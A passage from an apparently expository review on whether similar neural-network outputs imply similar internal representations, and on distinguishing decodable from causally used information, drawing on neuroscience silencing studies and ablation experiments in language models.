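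Braun and colleagues proved that their networks can generalize well or tolerate noisy inputs without a task-specific representation. The two adding networks show why: they give the same output for every input, so they make the same errors on new data and respond identically to noisy inputs. Tolerance of input noise does favor a small overall map from input to output, but the least-squares solutions also have such a map, and their hidden layers are nearly unconstrained.

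Noise in the weights, however, affects the two networks differently. Adding 0.1 to the first readout weight raises the original network's output for a from 1 to 1.1. The same change raises the transformed network's output from 1 to 2, because its hidden activation is ten times as large. Braun and colleagues showed that, with suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared readout weights. This sum is 6 for the original network and about 300 for the transformed one. The solutions that minimize it are the most robust to weight noise, and they all have task-specific representations.

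Training methods that favor small weights may therefore push networks towards similar representations. But the proofs do not cover how training arrives at a solution, and Braun and colleagues warn against assuming without a specific reason that similar function and similar representation go together.

### Networks with nonlinear units

Real networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. An arbitrary Q no longer cancels when a ReLU is between the two matrices. Positive rescaling still cancels, because multiplying a number by 10 before the ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it by 10 afterwards, so the transformation in the adding example would also work in a ReLU network.

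Braun and colleagues used this and other exact changes on networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained to recognize handwritten digits. They duplicated neurons and halved the outgoing weights, or they added neurons with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The activity of a neuron with zero outgoing weights may carry information that the original hidden layer lacks, and a probe could read it, but nothing later in the network depends on it, so the output stays the same.

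The results matched the linear theory. Rescaling and enlarging the networks could make the similarity matrix independent of the task without altering any output. Noise in the weights then damaged the rescaled and enlarged networks faster than the originals, although duplicated neurons averaged out some of the noise. A looser test required only that the predicted label of every training image stay the same. The activations for 1,024 training images were reshaped into a picture of two elephants without changing any of these labels, though the probabilities behind them may have changed.

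The researchers built these cases on purpose, but training also produces different solutions to the same task. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, and found very different internal solutions among networks that performed memory and decision tasks equally well. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) searched for unusual solutions by penalizing each new network if the activity of earlier networks linearly predicted its own. The resulting networks solved the same tasks without the stable activity states that standard solutions use to hold information.

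A representational difference with no visible effect on behavior may still affect behavior on inputs that haven't been tested. *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?* (Grant, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that extends the analysis to nonlinear networks, distinguishes differences that preserve the output for all possible inputs from those that held-out data can expose. If two models give identical answers on a test suite, a safety reviewer can't tell from those answers alone which kind of difference they have.

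Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks leave much less freedom than this. They prove that if two networks' activations are related by a linear map plus a constant shift at two adjacent layers, the units that the task requires must match one to one. If a task requires 300 units in a layer of 1,000, for example, at least 30 percent of the layer's units must match. They also prove that the alignment extends backwards from the last layer to the earlier ones.

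Yamins and Nayebi's results conflict with Braun and colleagues' findings less than they seem to. Yamins and Nayebi count ReLU units as matching even if one is a rescaled copy of the other, so the rescaling by Q in the example would count as alignment. Their strongest conclusions apply to minimal networks, which by definition have no idle or duplicate neurons. Braun and colleagues describe modern networks as heavily overparametrized, and a network with spare capacity can represent features that do not affect its outputs.

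### When outputs are nearly the same

Two language models never produce exactly the same probabilities, so the practical question is whether models with similar probabilities must also have similar representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for the last layer of a broad class of models that includes language models. Such a model has a vector g(y) for each token y and makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation for the text x.

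Earlier theorems show that if two models give exactly the same probabilities, their final activations are equal up to an invertible linear map, and their token vectors differ by a matching map that cancels it, just as Q⁻¹ cancels Q. The theorems require the final activations and the token vectors to span the whole space, which is possible only if there are more tokens than dimensions, as there usually are in language models. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

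Nielsen and colleagues proved that the conclusion fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map can align their final activations. In their construction, each label has a cluster of activations, and the second model arranges the clusters differently so that each label has different neighbors. Both models still assign the highest probability to the correct label, but they differ in which labels come second and third. Those labels receive less probability as the token vectors get longer.

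In a simulation, the KL divergence between the models was 0.89 with vectors of length 3 and 0.0001 with vectors of length 18. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of activations, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

Something similar happened in training. Image classifiers with only two dimensions in the final layer were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal even though they performed about equally well.

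A stricter measure of closeness does constrain the representation. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on how much the differences in log-probability vary, so that unlikely labels count too. If this distance is ε and the final layer has M dimensions, the dissimilarity of suitably transformed representations is at most 2Mε, out of a maximum of 1. For M = 4,096, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0001. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

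*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows the same gap in distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher classified bird images into 33 classes, and a linear probe could also read attributes such as crest color from its final layer. Students trained to minimize the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but probes recovered the attributes from them only slightly more often than chance (1 in 33). Students trained to match the logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, kept much more of this information.

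A difference of this kind could easily mislead an auditor. The teacher has a decodable feature for crest color and the student has almost none, but a bird classification test would not reveal this. The follow-up also proves that a small KL divergence bounds the difference in logits if every label has a probability of at least τ. The bound is too loose to help because it multiplies the KL divergence by 4(log τ)²/τ, which is about 760 million if the least likely token has a probability of one in a million.

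### Whether the readout is fixed or refitted

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a result that seems to contradict the adding and subtracting networks. They call two representations similar if both contain the same information about the input, and they prove that similar representations are also functionally similar for every task whose answer is a function of the input. The result also holds when an observer can use only a limited family of methods, such as linear maps, as long as combining two of these methods gives another method in the family.

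Almudévar and Ortega's definition of functional similarity resolves the contradiction. Two representations are functionally similar if both contain the same information about the answer, so that ideal readouts would predict it equally well. Almudévar and Ortega state that the models' own readouts need not agree. The subtracting network's hidden layer contains everything needed to add, and the network would add if its readout were changed to (1, 1). By their definition, it is functionally similar to the adding network, even though it answers −1 where the other answers 1.

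Taking b = (0, 1) as the input and the sum as the target, the two pairs of networks compare as follows:

| Pair of networks | Each with its own readout | Both with readout (1, 1) | Readouts refitted to give the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding network and its transformed version | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 1 |
| Adding network and subtracting network | 1 and −1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Only the first column of outputs is behavior. The last column, which Almudévar and Ortega's theorem covers, shows what the representations make available. Their experiments covered 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. They connected one model's layer to the rest of another model through a small trained layer, which amounts to refitting the readout. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the combined model almost always kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy. It often did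 so even when similarity was low. A difference in representation is therefore poor evidence of a difference in function, even with refitting.

Refitting can make models look more alike than they are. Smith et al. (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, used refitting to connect models trained on entirely different tasks, and even clustered random noise, to image classifiers, and the combinations still worked. The standard similarity scores involve refitting too. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed that two popular ones, CKA and CCA, measure the average agreement between the best linear readouts, fitted separately to each network. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that these scores were not designed to show that two systems share a mechanism.

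A decoder that is fitted once and then held fixed can suggest that a network's behavior has changed when it hasn't. Braun and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to a network's hidden layer, then let the weights drift between solutions to the same task. The decoder's error rose quickly, but the network's output stayed correct because its own readout changed along with the hidden layer. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they decode activity in a brain area without knowing how the rest of the brain uses it.

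The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the relationship as one-way. If two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, as it does in the subtracting network. Different representations do not imply different outputs, and the survey concludes that measures of representational similarity and output similarity cannot generally be expected to correlate. Most crosscoder studies compare models at a single middle layer, so they can also miss differences that arise only later in the model.

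### Why fine-tuned pairs are more informative

If two networks have the same linear readout W, their outputs differ by

W(h_A − h_B)

If both models use the same readout W, a difference in representation leaves behavior unchanged only if it lies along directions that W maps to zero. For example, the readout (1, 1) adds two hidden numbers, so its output stays the same when one rises by as much as the other falls. If the readouts can differ too, the second can also compensate for the difference in representation, as W₂Q⁻¹ does by undoing Q.

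This suggests that a representational difference is stronger evidence of a behavioral difference when it is between a model and its fine-tuned version than when it is between unrelated models. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so if it changes the later layers only slightly, those layers use a middle layer's activations in nearly the same way in both models. Qwen and Llama learned to use their activations separately, so some differences between their activations are expected even where they behave identically, and such differences are weak evidence that their behavior differs.

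The rule is an inference from the theory, and none of these studies tested it by comparing fine-tuned pairs of models with unrelated ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that most exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, which is consistent with the rule, but both of their pairs were unrelated. Fine-tuning also usually updates the later layers, which could compensate for changes in earlier ones. Results from Braun and colleagues suggest that the rule weakens as fine-tuning gets longer, because a network's weights can drift a long way without changing its output.

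For a fine-tuned pair, researchers can test the assumption of a fixed readout by passing the same activations through the remaining layers of both models and comparing the outputs. Experiments that transplant activations between language models rely on this assumption. But Llama's activations do not fit into Qwen's layers without a fitted map between the two, and fitting that map is a way of refitting the readout.

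## What neuroscience says about decodable and used information

Neuroscientists faced the problem of the unknown readout well before crosscoders existed. They can often use recordings of a brain area to tell what a person or animal is looking at. This shows that the information is decodable, but not that the brain uses it to produce behavior.

### The decoder's dictum

Much of the debate concerns functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. In a simple experiment, volunteers look at stripes tilted one way or the other over many trials. Researchers choose a brain region and use some of the trials to fit a linear classifier, which predicts the tilt by comparing a weighted sum of the region's voxel readings with a threshold. If the classifier labels the remaining trials correctly more often than chance, the region carries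 information about the tilt.

Researchers often go further and treat the ability to decode information from patterns of neural activity as strong evidence that the patterns represent it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call this inference the decoder's dictum in *Decoding the Brain*. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that neural activity represents information only if its function is to convey that information to downstream regions, which use it to produce successful behavior. Ritchie and colleagues also require that the information play a functional role. On both definitions, the dictum takes decodability as strong evidence that the brain uses the information. The framework in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a neural response by both the features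 it is sensitive to and its downstream effects.

The best argument for decoding starts from the fact that a linear classifier is simple, and a single neuron can compute something like the same weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear decoder succeeds, Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue, a downstream neuron that receives enough of the same activity could read the information too. Linear decoding therefore tests the format of the information as well as its presence. The retina holds all the information a person can see in a photograph, but its activity patterns for cats and dogs are entangled. A linear decoder trained on retinal activity could learn to tell one cat photograph from one dog photograph, but it should fail on new cats and dogs. If a decoder trained on activity from another region does succeed on new animals, that region's activity has probably already partly separated the two categories.

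If a decoder's statistical assumptions are wrong, it usually performs worse on new data, so the researcher is more likely to miss information than to detect information that isn't there.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas don't claim that decoding shows how the brain computes anything, and they warn against overinterpreting a decoder's weights. Suppose one voxel measures a signal plus noise, and its neighbor measures only the same noise. The best decoder subtracts the neighbor's measurement to cancel the noise, so the neighbor gets a large weight even though it contains no information about the stimulus.

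### Why a good decoder can mislead

Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind the dictum before arguing against it. On this reasoning, a classifier's success shows that information is latent in the activity. If the brain encodes that information, some procedure must be able to decode it. Linear classifiers are biologically plausible, so they can stand in for the brain's own procedure, and the brain can read any information they decode.

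Ritchie and colleagues object to using the classifier as a stand-in for the brain. Neuroscientists already distrust powerful nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not use. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too. A linear classifier will use any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can detect, and nothing in its training favors the difference that the brain relies on.

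The main example is the primary visual cortex, V1, whose neurons respond to edges at particular angles. Classifiers decode these angles well from functional MRI, but nobody is sure how. The neurons sit in columns narrower than a typical voxel, so the classifier probably doesn't detect the pattern of columns directly. It may instead rely on slight unevenness in how voxels sample the columns, a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the stimulus. So although V1 does represent angle, that may have little to do with why a decoder can recover it.

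Differences in decoding accuracy between brain regions don't reliably show which region represents a feature more strongly. Most neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet classifiers trained on functional MRI data decode motion better from V1. In one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, accuracy was 86 percent in V1 and 65 percent in MT and its neighboring areas. Nor does a failure to decode information show that a region lacks it. Recordings from single neurons show that certain areas of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but classifiers could not recover identity from functional MRI of the same areas.

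Ritchie and colleagues call the dictum false, and their examples undermine the claim that decoding is strong evidence by itself. The examples are still compatible with using decoding as one line of evidence among several.

### What the decoder has found

Researchers may mislabel the information that a classifier exploits, even if the brain uses it. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to separate brain responses to living and nonliving things. A colleague later finds the images without their labels. The living things all happen to be small and the nonliving things large, so the colleague trains a classifier for size on the same data, and it works equally well. No one can tell from these data whether the activity represents life, size, both or neither.

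A further experiment with large animals and small objects would separate size from whether something is living. Gessell and colleagues accept this as the practical remedy but note that another unnoticed property could always coincide with the labels. The ambiguity also makes errors hard to interpret. If the classifier labels a cow "nonliving", the brain may have mistaken the cow for an object, or the activity may correctly indicate that the cow is large.

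A classifier trained on two categories also ignores whatever they share. In another of their examples, a classifier separates cats from dogs by how friendly they are. It confidently labels a friendly teddy bear a dog, but it can only guess about a rabbit that is equally friendly and aloof, even though a rabbit has far more in common with cats and dogs than a teddy bear does. Low confidence can therefore mean that an item resembles neither category or that it resembles both.

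*Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations* (Popov, Ostarek and Tenison, 2018) demonstrates the labeling problem with a simulation in which the true code is known. The simulated brain represents the numbers from 0 to 99,999 in binary, with 17 digits standing in for 17 voxels. Linear regressions predict these binary digits from each number's five decimal digits. They are fitted on 90 percent of the numbers and tested on the other 10,000.

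For each test number, they ranked all 10,000 true binary patterns by their closeness to the predicted pattern. On average, the correct pattern ranked above about 70 percent of the others, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This region contains no decimal digits, though by the usual reasoning it would count as encoding them. The prediction works because the two codes are systematically related. The highest binary digit, for example, is 1 for every number from 65,536 up, so the first decimal digit nearly always determines it.

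Descriptions of latents can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a latent activates only on texts that are about Chinese politics and were translated from Chinese. Either property would explain the activations, and an automatic description that mentions only the politics could still score well on similar texts.

### Relating activity to behavior

Ritchie and colleagues propose using behavior as well, because behavior, unlike a classifier's accuracy, depends on how the brain decodes its signals. They want a psychological model that predicts behavior from the arrangement of the activity patterns. Signal detection theory, for instance, predicts that people answer faster when the evidence lies further from the boundary between two answers. In experiments by Carlson and Ritchie, volunteers did respond faster to images whose activity patterns lay further from a linear classifier's boundary. Ritchie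 and colleagues consider such results promising, but not proof of representation.

A simpler test compares trials on which people succeed and fail. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, scanned volunteers while they discriminated between shapes. The researchers could decode the shape's category from both early visual areas, which map the visual field, and the lateral occipital complex, a later visual region that responds to objects. If behavior depends on a pattern, the pattern should be weaker when people get the answer wrong. They found this only in the lateral occipital complex, so only that region's decodable information showed signs of a link to people's answers.

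The result depends on which behavior the researchers measure. Williams and colleagues found their link in the lateral part of the complex but not in its fusiform part. *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* compared activity with people's judgments of how alike two shapes looked, and found a link in the fusiform part but not the lateral part. The two parts may serve different judgments, so a pattern unrelated to one behavior may still matter for another.

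*Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) counts a feature of neural activity as part of the neural code only if it carries sensory information that the animal uses to choose its action. The feature's information about the stimulus and its information about the choice must intersect, so correlating with each separately isn't enough. The animal should tend to choose correctly on trials where the feature indicates the stimulus correctly, and to err on trials where the feature is wrong.

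Suppose an animal reports whether a light is on the left or the right and is correct on 80 of 100 trials. An observer can also infer the correct side on 80 trials from each of three features of the animal's neural activity, so an ordinary decoding analysis can't distinguish the features.

| Feature | Both correct | Only the feature correct | Only the animal correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
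| A | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The animal is correct on 76 of 80 trials (95 percent) when feature A is correct, but on only 4 of 20 (20 percent) when A is wrong. For feature B, the figures are 64 of 80 and 16 of 20, so the animal is correct 80 percent of the time whether B is right or wrong. B still matches the animal's choice on 68 trials (64 + 4), more than the 50 expected from guessing, but only because both tend to follow the light. Of the two features, A alone meets the intersection criterion.

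Feature C matches the choice on every trial, but the table can't show whether it determines the choice or is a copy of the decision that another area sends back afterwards. Panzeri and colleagues therefore propose combining this analysis with intervention on the neural activity. *Quantifying How Much Sensory Information in a Neural Code Is Relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) replaces the yes-or-no criterion with an amount of information.

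### Silencing areas that predict the choice

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested whether signals that predict a decision also cause it. Rhesus monkeys watched a moving pattern and reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from area MT and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity rises gradually during a decision, as if the neurons were adding up evidence.

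A neuron's choice probability measures how well its activity predicts the choice across trials with identical stimuli. It is 0.5 if the activity is unrelated to the choice and 1 if the activity predicts the choice perfectly. The mean was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so these recordings suggest LIP as the more likely site of the decision.

Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and used electrodes a millimeter away to confirm that activity had stopped.

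| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

Silencing MT badly impaired the monkeys' judgment. The impairment disappeared when the researchers moved the pattern to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons didn't cover, so the drug had not simply made the monkeys drowsy. Silencing LIP had no measurable effect on this task, but it did affect another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the affected side about 9 percent less often, and their eye movements were less accurate. This showed that the injections had worked and that LIP's activity mattered for some behavior.

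LIP activity can correlate strongly with the choice even if the decision is made elsewhere and reaches LIP through feedback. In that case, LIP would resemble feature C in the table. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* raises the same concern about choice probabilities in other parts of the monkey brain.

Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, made a similar comparison across the whole upper surface of the cortex. Mice saw a striped pattern on a left screen, a right screen, both or neither. They earned water by turning a wheel towards the pattern with the higher contrast, or by holding the wheel still if neither screen showed one. The researchers imaged activity across the cortex and also had electrode recordings from 5,898 cortical neurons in the same task.

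Signals about the pattern appeared mainly in visual cortex and in secondary motor cortex, a frontal area. Signals that the mouse was about to move appeared almost everywhere. About 20 percent of the neurons in primary somatosensory cortex and 15 percent in primary motor cortex predicted movement, compared with 3 percent in primary visual cortex.

The researchers then used a laser to silence one of 52 sites, chosen at random on each trial. When both screens showed equal patterns, silencing visual cortex on one side of the brain reduced choices of the opposite screen by 35 percent, and silencing the frontal area reduced them by 22 percent. Across sites, the size of this bias correlated closely with how well the site's activity encoded the pattern. But how well a site's activity predicted movement was unrelated to how silencing it affected the decision to move. Silencing primary motor cortex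 slowed the wheel by about a fifth but did not change the share of trials with a movement.

In this experiment, decodability was a good guide to whether the brain used information about the stimulus, but a poor guide for information about the movement. Stimulus information had to travel through particular areas to affect the choice. Movement information was widespread, probably in part because the areas that produce the movement send it to many other areas. Choice signals in LIP fit the same pattern. A correlation with the output seems to be weaker evidence of use than a correlation with the input, although two experiments in two species don't establish a general rule.

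Zatka-Haas and colleagues also used the recordings to predict the effects of silencing. They fitted a model in which a weighted sum of activity in the visual and frontal areas determines the probability of each response, using no silencing data to set the weights. With one area's activity set to zero, the model predicted that silencing visual cortex would produce more turns in the wrong direction and that silencing the frontal area would not. A further experiment produced results similar to these predictions. This is about as close as the brain studies come to forecasting behavior from a representation, but it still depended on intervention, because the researchers included only those two areas after silencing had shown that they mattered.

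### When the intervention misleads

Silencing an area can also give the wrong answer about whether a behavior depends on it. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) compared sudden inactivation with permanent damage to the same areas. Briefly inactivating the motor cortex of rats severely disrupted a learned sequence of movements, yet the skill recovered by itself after permanent lesions. Similarly, zebra finches' song broke down when the researchers silenced the area Nif, but returned within days after they destroyed it.

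In the birds, the researchers traced the discrepancy to HVC, an area downstream of Nif that controls song. Suddenly losing input from Nif disturbed HVC's activity. Over the following days, HVC's activity stabilized and the song came back, so HVC could produce the song without Nif. The temporary experiment alone would have suggested that the song depends on information in Nif.

Permanent lesions can mislead in the other direction, by making structures that matter look unnecessary when they are destroyed one at a time. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, discusses the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that lose one of them have only temporary difficulties because the other can take over, but animals that lose both have lasting difficulties.

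This possibility also weakens the negative result for LIP. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. They also placed both targets on the same side, to limit help from the other half of the brain, and still saw no clear impairment. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, a later study of four monkeys, found deficits and showed that the animals compensated for them on two time scales. LIP may therefore contribute to such decisions. Choice probability is still a poor guide to the size of an area's contribution, since inactivating MT had by far the larger effect even though its choice probability was lower than LIP's.

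### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can record every number a language model computes, whereas a voxel averages over roughly 630,000 neurons by Gessell and colleagues' estimate. They can also run the same prompt with a feature intact and then with it removed, and attribute any difference in the output probabilities to the removal. Katz and colleagues had to compare separate sessions, and a monkey's attention or strategy might have shifted between them. A model with fixed weights doesn't relearn a skill between runs, so it has no equivalent of the rats' and finches' slow recovery.

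Recording all of a model's activations does not stop a classifier from using any pattern that separates the labels, and high-dimensional activations give it more patterns to use. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 4,000 prompts perfectly, even if the researcher assigns the labels by tossing a coin. Only a test on new prompts can expose this overfitting. Even that test cannot reveal which of two properties the classifier detects if they coincide in both the training prompts and the new ones.

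Interventions within a single run of a model can mislead in the same two ways. Other components may carry the same information, as the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus do, so that removing one feature changes little. An abrupt change may also give later layers activations unlike any in training, so a drop in performance may reflect the disturbance, as it did in HVC, rather than the loss of the information.

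Choice probability has no direct equivalent in language models, because it relies on a brain responding differently to the same stimulus on different trials. A language model computes the same activations each time it reads the same text, apart from small numerical effects, and its answers vary only because the output tokens are chosen at random. To apply the intersection criterion, researchers have to compare different prompts that share a property, such as harmful requests that the model refuses and ones that it answers. These prompts will also differ in other ways, which raises the same problem as the small animals and large objects.

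Feedback is easier to exclude in a language model than in a brain. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, silencing the superior colliculus made activity in LIP build up for longer and reach a higher rate before the monkey decided, even though the colliculus seems to act downstream of LIP. In a standard language model, later layers can't affect earlier ones while the model processes a given token. They can still affect them through the text, because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. Once the model has written "I can't help with that", a probe could detect the refusal in activations that had no part in the decision. A feature that predicts refusal is therefore more likely to have contributed to the decision if it is active before the model writes the first word of its answer.

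## Removing a feature to see whether the model needs it

If a model uses a feature, removing the feature should change the model's output. To test this by ablation, researchers run the model on a prompt, remove the feature from the activations at some layer, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of a normal run. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which applies ablation to a property that a probe has found in the activations. Researchers delete the directions the probe relies on and check whether the model can still do its task. Later studies build on this idea to distinguish information a probe can decode from information the model uses.

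### Zero ablation, mean ablation and projection

Take a latent whose value on some token is f and whose decoder vector d has length 1. Zero ablation sets the latent to zero, which changes the activation h to

h − f d

Mean ablation sets the latent to f̄, its average over a large collection of prompts:

h − (f − f̄) d

Projecting out the direction ignores the latent's value and removes whatever the activation has along d:

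h − (h · d) d

If f is 3, f̄ is 0.5 and the activation extends 3.4 along d, the three methods subtract 3, 2.5 and 3.4 times d.

Zero ablation works well for dictionary latents because they are inactive on most tokens, so later layers often receive activations without them. But many neurons and attention heads contribute something on every prompt, and later layers may rely on the constant part of that contribution as an offset. Mean ablation keeps the constant part and removes only what varies with the prompt. However, the mean may be a value that never occurs. For example, a direction that is +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0. Projection also removes parts of the feature that the latent missed, but it removes part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with d. Some researchers prefer resampling, which copies the value from another prompt, but the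 result depends on which prompt they draw.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that the outcome can also depend on whether researchers measure probabilities, logit differences or accuracy, and on the prompts that supply the replacement values.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. On their scale, λ = 1 is a neuron's normal value for a statement, λ = −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. Replacing the neuron's value with v corresponds to

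λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's two values and Δ is its value for the opposite statement minus its value for the original.

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4, which pushes the signal four times as far towards "false" as the false statement does, instead of neutralizing it. Setting it to an overall mean of 4 gives λ = 0, as intended. But for a second pair with values 4.6 and 4.4, the same mean gives λ = −5. The same ablation can therefore be far more extreme on one prompt than on another.

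### What null and positive results show

If an ablation doesn't change the measured behavior, the model doesn't need that direction at that layer to produce the behavior on those prompts. It may still need the direction for another behavior. An earlier step may already have used the information, or another component may also supply it.

If removing a feature changes the model's output, the output depended on something the removal disturbed. To attribute the change to the feature, researchers should show that removing random directions of the same size has less effect and that unrelated abilities remain intact. Even then, the feature's description may be wrong, and a second model without the feature may produce the same behavior in another way.

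### Matching brackets, a task with a known solution

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The correct solution to this task is known. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent opening bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. The models chose correctly at least 98 percent of the time when the matching bracket was at least 10 positions back.

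The researchers looked for three quantities in the models. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in the example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree that the nesting forms. The third is which bracket is at the top of the stack. Probes on the final layer's activations recovered all three, though not equally well. In the widest model, the correlation between the probe's estimate and the true value was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance, and the probe for the top of the stack was always right.

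Sharma and colleagues then projected out the directions that the probes had found. Removing the depth directions caused no loss of accuracy on four harder versions of the task. For distance, they removed increasingly large sets of directions from the 64-dimensional activations and compared the damage with that from random sets of the same size:

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions (points) | Accuracy lost, random directions (points) |
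|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Removing eight distance directions barely changed the model's accuracy, while removing eight random ones cut it by almost half. Without the random comparison, the 31.6-point drop from removing 16 distance directions might look like evidence that the model uses distance.

They tested the top of the stack by interfering with attention, the process by which each token draws information from earlier ones. In the second layer, the position that must predict a closing bracket gives at least 98 percent of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking this connection lowered accuracy on the harder versions of the task by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

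The contrast is less clear than it looks, because the researchers used different interventions for different quantities. When they projected out the direction for the top of the stack, the effect was much smaller than when they blocked the connection. Projection thus largely failed to detect a quantity that the model certainly uses, so its null results for depth and distance are weaker evidence that the model doesn't use them.

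One likely reason is that the researchers removed the distance information too late to affect how the model finds the matching bracket. They removed it at the end of the second layer, where the probes read activations, and a further experiment showed that the model has found the bracket by then. In that experiment, they changed an opening bracket so that the model chose the wrong closing one, then copied in activations from the original string. This restored almost no correct answers when done before the second layer's attention step, and all of them when done after it.

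Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe's directions earlier in the computation, from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. The share of attention on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed and by 0.89 with 32 removed. They conclude that the attention step probably uses this information. They don't report a comparison with removing random directions for this test, so some of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

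The null result for depth also depends on the measure. A string at the maximum depth must close a bracket next, so depth helps predict whether the next token is an opening or a closing bracket. The accuracy score covers only which closing bracket the model chooses, so it would not show whether the model had lost the ability to make this prediction.

The researchers repeated the attention test with models trained on simple English sentences, in which the verb had to agree with a subject several words earlier. Blocking the connection from subject to verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model had learned to use the first layer as well, and accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers blocked the connection in both layers.

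### Encoding and use in larger models

In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) compared the encoding and use of temporal horizon across the attention heads of seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Temporal horizon is how far into the future a sentence refers, such as whether a household will put money into savings "this afternoon" or "in five years". They measured encoding by training a probe on each head's output. To measure use, they ran the model on the near-term sentence, replaced one head's activation with its activation from the long-term version, and recorded how much the model's output changed.

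They then listed the ten heads that encoded the horizon best and the ten that affected the output most. When the sentences named the time explicitly, the two lists shared no heads in six models and one head in the seventh. When the sentences only implied the time, the lists shared at most three heads.

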